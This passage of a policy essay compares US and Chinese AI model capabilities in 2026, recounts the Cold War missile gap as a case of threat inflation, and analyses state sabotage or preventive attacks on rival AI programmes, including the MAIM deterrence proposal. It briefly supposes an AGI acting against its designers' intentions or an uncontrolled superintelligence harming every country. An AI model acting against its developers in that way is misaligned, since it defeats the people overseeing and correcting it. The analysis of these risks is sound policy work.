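Even a released model may be more capable than it appears to a foreign tester. American companies add safeguards that block dangerous requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, tested several American models with some of these safeguards switched off, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A Chinese agency with an ordinary account would get refusals instead, and might wrongly conclude that the models couldn't do what it asked.

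The leading Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This let CAISI test Chinese models on its own servers. American officials can so examine many of China's best models more closely than Chinese officials can examine America's. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their models' weights, American estimates of their models' capabilities would become less reliable.

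It is even harder to judge what a model would add to military power. That depends on whether an armed force can connect the model to sensors, weapons and communications, train people to use it, and keep it working under attack, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

Tests can imitate cyber operations more closely than any other military use of AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attacked a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

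The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The testers also gave the model initial access and built in a route for the attack. The model's one success is therefore poor evidence that it could break into a well-defended military network. The nine failures are not very reassuring either, because a real attacker can try many times against many weakly defended targets.

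### Who gains from a wrong estimate

The people who know most about a system often have reasons to exaggerate or hide what it can do. Companies, for example, want to attract customers and investors. Z.ai said that its GLM-5.2 model fell between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding tests. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have leaked into training data. By July 2026, Z.ai's market value had risen to about $65 billion, from $7 billion when it went public in January, so its investors could lose a lot of money if its reputation suffered.

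Armed forces and their contractors can use a frightening account of a rival to justify a larger budget, and a government may bluff to deter its enemies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake. Other countries could then spend heavily pursuing something that may be impossible. States also have reasons to conceal real advances. Revealing a new way of breaking into computers, for instance, gives the targets a chance to fix the flaw.

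Independent testing helps, but outside testers depend on companies for access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that government agencies develop the ability to check claims about AI without relying entirely on companies.

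Government testing has its own conflicts of interest. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips, and a large American lead reflects well on the administration's policy. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's precautions give some reason to trust its results. For its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it chose its tests before it knew the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

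### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are in months. Analysts find the earliest American model that was as good as a new Chinese one and count the time between the two releases. This shows how long Chinese developers took to match that American model, which may differ from how long they will need to match today's best models.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading models. It performed like GPT-5, although the tests DeepSeek chose made it look comparable to models only two months old. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. These cyber figures come from exercises and simulated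 networks, so they measure how well models perform set tasks, not what a country's hackers could achieve with them.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate. This figure leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open American ones, but people often use it to measure the gap between the United States and China because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

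The estimated lag also depends on the index used. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in CAISI's tests but only 3.4 months behind in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal project that uses Artificial Analysis's index. At the end of November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and measures against copying took effect.

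Reports of a much smaller gap usually give it as a percentage. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites an October Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, also gives the 3 percent figure.

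A gap of a few percent on a benchmark is compatible with a lag of many months, because the size of the percentage depends on how hard the tasks are. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, then a leading American model, show how much it can vary:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
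| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Public coding test (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| CAISI's private coding test (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) | 39 |

CAISI's statistical method explains part of the pattern. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

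1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

On CAISI's published scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, and every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 14 times as high. On an easy task that the DeepSeek model solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.8 percent of the time, a gap of less than 3 points. If the DeepSeek model solves a task half of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time, a gap of 43 points. Benchmarks mix easier and harder tasks, so the gap between average scores usually falls between these two figures.

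The way a test is set up can also change scores by more than the gap between models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used an instruction from Z.ai on how to format answers. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, which is more than the entire gap in Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

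How Chinese companies reached this level is also disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claims that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If the committee is right, Chinese companies may find it harder to take the lead than to follow closely. But a copied capability is as dangerous in a cyberattack as an original one. The committee has a reason to stress the weaknesses and dangers of Chinese models, because it wants Congress to support American alternatives.

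The evidence best supports a lag of roughly four to eight months between released models in 2026. The larger gaps on private tests suggest that the lag for new and difficult work is in the upper half of that range. These measurements cannot show who is ahead inside the laboratories or in military use.

### Errors in both directions

Experts have also underestimated AI, so it would be a mistake to discount every impressive claim. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the specialists said 8.6 percent and the superforecasters said 2.3 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

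A single surprise doesn't prove the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a probability of 8.6 percent do sometimes happen. But the institute found that both groups had also underestimated progress on other benchmarks, and the superforecasters had been further off. These forecasts covered only test results, and people can underestimate how fast scores will rise while overestimating how soon the technology will change an economy or an army.

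Test designers have made similar mistakes. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra took fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

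A government may overestimate a rival's current AI model because it believes the company's inflated test score, yet fail to anticipate how capable the next model will be. Averaging optimistic and pessimistic opinions will not reliably correct these errors, because one is about current capabilities and the other is about future progress. Analysts would have to test current models under realistic conditions and separately track how accurate their forecasts were.

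## How misjudged threats have led to excessive responses

A wrong estimate of a rival does little harm until a government acts on it. A response is disproportionate if it is larger than an accurate estimate of the threat would justify, even if that estimate became available only later. Underreaction, the opposite error, is doing too little about a real threat.

Officials act unreasonably when they ignore good evidence that a threat is smaller than they feared. If that evidence appears only after they have acted, their response may have been excessive without being foolish, and better intelligence would have helped more than better judgement.

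An overestimated threat usually leads to an excessive response in stages. Analysts make a forecast from thin evidence, and someone with a stake in the matter publicises the most alarming version. Legislators ask why the government is not doing more, and the government funds a new programme. The rival then responds with a programme of its own. The best-documented example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, because both the American forecasts and the actual Soviet missile numbers are now public.

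### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within three months it had launched the first two satellites. In December, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history written for the CIA, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact.

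By the summer of 1959, the Soviets had completed only 25 of the 30 to 40 ICBM tests that a panel of outside experts had expected. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, though it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

In February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 35 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of that year and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. Later analysis found that the Soviets had four on both dates. The agencies had based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two, so they were largely estimating what the Soviets could build.

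Analysts also misread the Soviet tests. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was still flying regularly from the test range, and they assumed that a missile tested so steadily would soon be widely deployed. But the SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support facilities and ran on supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model, and continued testing was as consistent with that plan as with wide deployment.

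The analysts should have given more weight to what they could not find. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a force of 500 ICBMs would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. In April 1960, a group from several agencies finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range.

The Air Force thought that the agencies were missing the evidence because American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The Army's intelligence chief disagreed. In a footnote to the agencies' joint estimate of August 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, he wrote that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, although the Army's forecast was also too high.

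| Date of forecast | Main or CIA forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | no separate figure | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | no separate figure | about 250 |

The true number in mid-1963 was 91.

### How the gap became political

Politicians were arguing about the missile gap long before anyone could measure it. In 1959 the US defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build.

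This was a better method, but it looked like a trick to sceptical senators. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a Senate hearing a week later, asked why the government had changed its method. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, answered that he had better evidence than before, but he could not say much about it even in a closed session because that might have exposed his sources. Meanwhile, Air Force generals said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's nuclear forces. Senators including Johnson and John F. Kennedy, who both ran for national office that year, backed the generals.

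Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a more intensive search for Soviet missiles. According to Parkinson and Potter, the controversy led directly to the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down the American spy plane and captured its pilot. The plane would have photographed two real ICBM sites. After its loss the United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union, so the political pressure for an answer had deprived the agencies of their best source of evidence. The August estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

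Satellites soon replaced the plane. The first usable photographs arrived that August, and in December a satellite photographed an ICBM site. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* says that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, studied the satellite pictures himself and stated in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. In May CIA staff were using *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) to prepare officials for a lower estimate of Soviet ICBMs. A year earlier the agency had forecast 150 for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy had forecast 50 and the Air Force 200.

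The agencies settled the question in September 1961 with *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the US State Department later published. They estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, following the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this estimate counted "exactly four", but analysts established that number only later. By Ellsberg's count the United States had about 40 ICBMs, so it was ahead by any of these figures.

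### The build-up and the Soviet answer

The United States went ahead with a large build-up anyway. By 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. In the September 1961 estimate, American analysts had predicted that new American missile sites, built to survive attack, would increasingly affect how many missiles the Soviets wanted.

The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States but, by the same estimate, had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach American cities. This set off the Cuban Missile Crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Historians still debate how much Khrushchev wanted to correct the imbalance and how much to protect Cuba from invasion. The Soviets then built ICBMs rapidly and overtook the United States in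 numbers around 1970.

The American build-up probably made the Soviet one larger or faster, but nobody can say by how much. It does not explain the whole Soviet build-up, because the agencies believed in 1961 that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBMs, and Penkovsky warned that they would eventually have many. Belfield and Ruhl blame the American sprint for hastening the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

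The American build-up was disproportionate as a response to a Soviet lead, and from September 1961 the government had a good enough estimate to know this. There were other reasons to buy some of the missiles. Those in protected silos and on submarines were harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers at airfields, so they made American forces less vulnerable however many missiles the Soviets had. This could justify replacing vulnerable forces with safer ones, but not, by itself, a force of more than 1,700 missiles.

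### The bomber gap and the German bomb

The missile gap followed a similar scare about aircraft. In 1955 Western observers at a Moscow air show saw more new heavy bombers than they had expected, possibly because the same few aircraft flew past more than once. American intelligence then forecast that the Soviets would have several hundred by the end of the decade. In August 1960 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 135 heavy bombers and tankers, and expected the number to decline after 1961. By then the United States had built hundreds of B-52 bombers, partly to close a gap that had never existed. This experience could have made the agencies more cautious about Soviet missiles, but the launch of Sputnik seemed to show that the Soviets could surprise them.

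The wartime American atomic bomb project is a harder case. Many of the scientists who called for it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Belfield and Ruhl note that in June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme, because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years and the army needed the resources sooner. The American project cost 0.4 percent of national output in 1944. The Soviet Union also stole secrets from it, which helped the Soviets build their own bomb sooner.

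In hindsight, the Manhattan Project was a disproportionate response to the German threat, but Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to press for it in 1942, given how little they knew. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. The case for speed weakened once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb in time, yet the work continued.

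### When the feared threat was real

These examples are not a random sample of threats, so they don't show that alarm about a rival is usually unfounded. False alarms make better cautionary tales than correct warnings. Governments have also underreacted. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949.

Some of the warnings made during the missile gap were accurate. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs but kept their estimate of shorter-range missiles almost unchanged, with more confidence than before. America's European allies therefore faced a threat about as large as they had feared. The agencies also correctly predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. If the American government had concluded from the 1961 count that Soviet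 missiles were harmless, it would soon have been proved wrong.

Early alarm was most clearly useful in intelligence. Satellites and extra analysts would have been worth having whether the Soviets had four missiles or four hundred, and they helped the government find out the real number. Such measures rarely turn out to be excessive, because they are useful even if the worst forecast is wrong. A large offensive force is a worse precaution because it takes years to build, is hard to give up and alarms the rival.

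### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style AGI project, a proposal that fit the thinking of much of Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the beliefs then popular in American policy circles that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. To anyone who accepted all of this and believed that China was racing, a crash programme would have seemed a natural conclusion.

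The evidence that China was racing was weak. The article points out that AI+, the Chinese government's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one effort, which a state project to build AGI would almost certainly require. The article also contrasts the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. This comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out large companies such as Alibaba, whose chief executive has said he wants to build superintelligence.

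Transformer is not a neutral source. The article's writer co-wrote the academic paper it draws on, *When the chips are down* (2026), with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The site's main funder also funded some of the research groups that shaped President Joe Biden's policy of restricting China's access to chips, though the article discloses this and criticizes those groups.

The commission could only advise, and the administration that took office in January 2025 chose a different strategy. Several of its officials did not think AGI was near, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was a harmful distraction. The administration wanted to win by removing regulation and persuading other countries to use American technology. It left private companies to build advanced models, and they were already spending far more than any government project of the 1940s.

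None of the main AI plans that the Chinese government published between 2017 and March 2026 sets out a sprint to AGI. Judging by those plans, the proposed project would have been disproportionate as a response to a Chinese state sprint. However, the plans cannot rule out a secret programme, and some supporters wanted the project to keep America's lead whatever China was doing. Since the US government did not adopt the proposal, it is better described as an inflated recommendation than as an excessive response.

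### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. Investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. By the summer its shares had passed their earlier peak. Investors could reverse their overreaction far more easily than a government can reverse an arms programme.

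David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, used R1 to argue against regulation. He said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which he claimed had "hamstrung" American companies. But Transformer reports that Trump revoked the order on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. The reaction to the model therefore cannot have caused the decision, and Sacks was using R1 to defend it afterward.

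DeepSeek's R1 was a real achievement, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier since then. Anyone who had thought them years behind was right to be surprised and to reconsider. But using R1 to justify deregulation can fairly be called disproportionate. Sacks needed evidence that Biden's order had slowed American companies, and a strong Chinese model does not show that. Later in 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took the government's own tests of DeepSeek's models as proof of American dominance, yet the administration did not conclude that it now had room for more safety rules.

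### Decisions about new models in 2026

A similar argument delayed a White House executive order in May 2026. The order would have let developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release. Trump postponed it at the last moment, according to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Trump said the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

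If such a review delayed every American release by a month, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, since Chinese models are four to eight months behind. The delay would not accumulate from one model to the next, because laboratories could continue their research while they waited. A voluntary review would reduce the lead by even less. Fear of losing the lead was therefore a poor reason to weaken the order, unless officials expected the review to become much longer or compulsory.

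In June 2026 the US government also reacted to the power of an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, by briefly suspending foreign nationals' access to it. The suspension's short length limited the disruption, and a pause can give officials time to find out what a model can do. But the short length does not show that the fear was unfounded, since a government may lift a restriction because it has found a better safeguard. To call the suspension disproportionate, a critic would have to show that foreign users could not have done serious harm with the model, or that a narrower measure would have stopped them. The second argument is more promising, because nationality is a crude guide to who is dangerous.

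Rivals respond to restrictions as well as to weapons. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's responses as a snowball effect. It predicts that a cornered China would look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. So far, China has mostly responded with trade measures, such as its controls on rare earths. Even so, a government considering technology restrictions should weigh the likely response against the expected benefits.

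### Threat inflation and honest caution

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as stronger or more hostile than the evidence supports. The political scientist Jack Snyder studied how groups that gain from rivalry and know more than the public have exaggerated foreign threats. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in the technology industry's lobbying about China.

The Air Force of 1960 fits Snyder's description well. It operated the bombers and ICBMs that a missile gap would have justified, and it kept a long list of suspected Soviet launch sites largely to itself. The chairman of the committee reviewing the evidence, himself an Air Force colonel, had to demand a written copy.

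AI companies also know things that governments do not, and some have profited from fear of China. Transformer gives several examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In the same period, his company won a $249 million defence contract. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar effort to beat China and soon afterwards launched a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres.

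Companies have used the threat of Chinese AI to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, calls the idea of an arms race a "critical asset" for American AI firms. At least some of those citing the threat probably chose their policy first.

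However, a claim can be true even if the people making it stand to gain from it. The Army and Navy had their own reasons to doubt the missile gap, since they competed with the Air Force for money, yet they were closest to the truth. Rendall and colleagues accept that some people who warn of a race with China believe what they say.

Honest planners can also overestimate a threat because they consider being unprepared much worse than preparing needlessly. Suppose that preparing for an attack means a loss of 1 unit, being caught unprepared means a loss of 20, and preparation prevents that whole loss of 20. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5 percent. A planner who thinks the chance is 10 percent is right to prepare, even though the attack will probably never come. But if preparation also provokes the rival into a build-up that adds a loss of 3 units, the threshold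 rises to 20 percent, and the same planner should not prepare. Worst-case planning often goes wrong because planners leave out the harm from provoking the rival. It also goes wrong when the public comes to expect the planners' worst case, as happened with Soviet missiles.

Motives are hard to prove, so watching how people respond to new evidence is more useful. Between August 1960 and September 1961, the CIA cut its forecast of Soviet missile launchers for mid-1963 from 400 to about 100. The Air Force had access to the same photographs and still predicted 250. Its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders would not settle for less than military superiority, and anyone sure of that can always explain a lack of evidence for launchers by assuming the Soviets hid them.

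Claims that the AI threat is exaggerated need the same test. Around 2023, Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compared fears of an "AI gap" to the missile gap and estimated that Chinese language models were one to three years behind American ones. The measured lag is now four to eight months. The smaller lag weakens the case for complacency about China, but it is little evidence of whether the Chinese state is racing. AI capabilities are harder to count than missile launchers, so arguments about AI threats may continue long after governments have responded to those threats.

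## Fear of a decisive lead: sabotage and preventive attack

The most dangerous way to overreact to a rival's AI programme would be to attack it. A government makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the rival is about to strike. An attack driven by fear of a rival's AI would usually be preventive, since training a model is not an act of war. The attacker might corrupt software, sabotage power supplies or bomb data centres.

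A government may consider a preventive attack when it expects to lose power to a rival and no promise from that rival can reassure it. Suppose China were close to superintelligence and promised never to use it against the United States. Chinese leaders might mean it, but once they had a decisive advantage nobody could make them keep the promise, and their successors might think differently. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can make fighting now look better than bargaining later, even to a government that would prefer peace.

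### When an attack seems worthwhile

An attack makes sense on the attacker's own terms only if

p × q × L > C.

Here p is the chance that the attack works, and q is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the rival will gain a decisive lead without an attack. L is the loss the attacker would suffer from that lead, and C is the loss it would suffer from attacking, including any retaliation. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

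Suppose that p is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 15. A government then expects to gain from attacking if it puts the chance of a decisive rival lead above 0.3. If the true chance is 0.1, an attack prevents an average loss of 5 but causes the attacker a loss of 15, so a well-informed government holds back. A government that wrongly believes the chance is 0.5 expects to prevent a loss of 25, so it attacks. It expects a net gain of 10 but suffers an average net loss of 10. The calculation leaves out the harm to the victim.

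The case for attacking depends as much on the harm an attack would cause, C, as on fear of the rival. If C were above 50, no belief about the rival could justify an attack, because even if the rival were certain to gain a decisive lead, attacking would be worth only 0.5 × 100 = 50. A nuclear war would easily do that much harm. Anyone who recommends attacking a nuclear power's data centers must therefore believe that the fighting would probably stay limited.

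States also find it hard to predict whether an attack will work. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and Iraq then put more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. An attack on a rival's AI programme could likewise delay the rival while making it more determined and secretive. A year's delay helps only if the attacker can use that year to change who ends up ahead.

### What leaders would have to believe

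The most careful study of these pressures is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Its framework has four variables: how power is likely to shift, how well preventive strategies would work, how much a state would lose by using them, and whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has become stronger, even if it does not invade.

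The simple condition above covers the first three variables but assumes the rival would use its lead to do harm. If the attacker thinks there is only an even chance of that, the threshold in the illustration rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The same technology forecast is therefore more dangerous between governments that already expect to fight each other.

Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The risk is higher if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and higher still if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. A leader who doubts any one of these claims has a reason to wait. For instance, if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may still have time to catch up.

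They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI first. People in the public debate often assume the opposite, that a desperate laggard would strike the leader. But the laggard would be attacking a stronger opponent and guessing at what AGI can do, while a state that already has AGI no longer has to guess and may think its new capabilities make an attack easy and safe. If the finding is right, the United States is at least as plausible an attacker as China, because it is ahead.

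History somewhat supports the low estimate. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, though some Americans wanted to. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test and decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. But these are only two cases, and the leaders involved did not think that one breakthrough would settle the rivalry for good.

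According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do may add to the pressure for preventive action, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The pressure could continue after one country has AGI if others then challenge its position.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence on how such beliefs affect advice. It reports on a series of exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had,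 which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. The exercises do not show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice, since people who favour force may also be more likely to believe in such advantages. An aggressive response also need not mean an attack. Still, it is worrying that a dispute over the definition of AGI could affect how quickly officials think they must act.

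Root gets a similar result from game theory. His game becomes less stable when he adds the possibility that an AGI breakthrough will produce "wonder weapons".

### The dilemma of informing leaders

If belief in AI's power makes an attack more likely, people who try to convince governments of that power may increase the danger. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes this as a trap for anyone who works on AI policy. They can tell policymakers how much AI may change the world, or they can mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI will be stabilising. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which regularly warns governments about powerful AI, so the problem applies to his own work.

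Accurate information restrains leaders who have exaggerated the threat, but it may provoke leaders who have underestimated it. In the illustration, correcting a government that puts the chance of a decisive rival lead at 0.5 when the true chance is 0.1 prevents an attack. But if the true chance is 0.4 and the government believes it is 0.1, an accurate briefing raises its estimate above the threshold of 0.3 and gives it a reason to attack.

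A government that learns AI is dangerous to its makers has a reason to slow down its own programme, but also a reason to stop its rival's, because a superintelligence that nobody controls could harm every country. Warning of accidents in the hope of cooperation may therefore strengthen the case for sabotage.

Keeping leaders uninformed is still a poor answer, because they will find out eventually, perhaps in the middle of a crisis and from a company or military service with its own interests to promote. Giving them a fuller account would be better. A leader told only that AGI will be powerful has heard about L and q. To judge whether to attack, the leader also needs to know how long it takes to turn a capable model into military strength, how little an attack might achieve, and how the rival might retaliate. Most of that information is a reason for caution.

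Leaders do not always hear why attacking a rival's AGI might fail. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND told senators in March 2025 that AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon" and that it might act against its designers' intentions. Both warnings are reasonable, but on their own they give leaders only reasons to fear a rival's AGI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt once ran Google.

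Mazarr quotes and explains their reasoning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* before criticising it. The argument begins with a state that tries to build superintelligence alone. If the state succeeds and keeps control, it could dominate its rivals as the conquistadors dominated the Aztecs. If it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. Rivals have reason to fear for their survival in either case, so they will disable the project rather than wait for the outcome.

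States that fear a rival's decisive lead could begin with covert operations to spoil a training run and, if those fail, move to physical attacks. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives computing and energy infrastructure as the possible targets of physical strikes. Because every state knows that its rivals can do this, none should dare to seek a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that this mutual deterrence already exists between the AI powers.

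MAIM is one part of a wider strategy in which governments would also keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and stay competitive in AI. The proposal does not permanently rule out superintelligence. A passage quoted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* allows for AI that improves itself, but only in a controlled environment with extensive oversight and without extreme competitive pressure.

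The main alternative Hendrycks had in mind was a Manhattan Project to win the race outright. He told Lawfare that such a plan is not robust because a country cannot assume it will have a substantial lead. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models supports this point. Katzke and Futerman also reject such a race, but they want states to verify each other's restraint instead of threatening to attack.

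### Would the threat work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr summarised their objections in a later essay. They doubt that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

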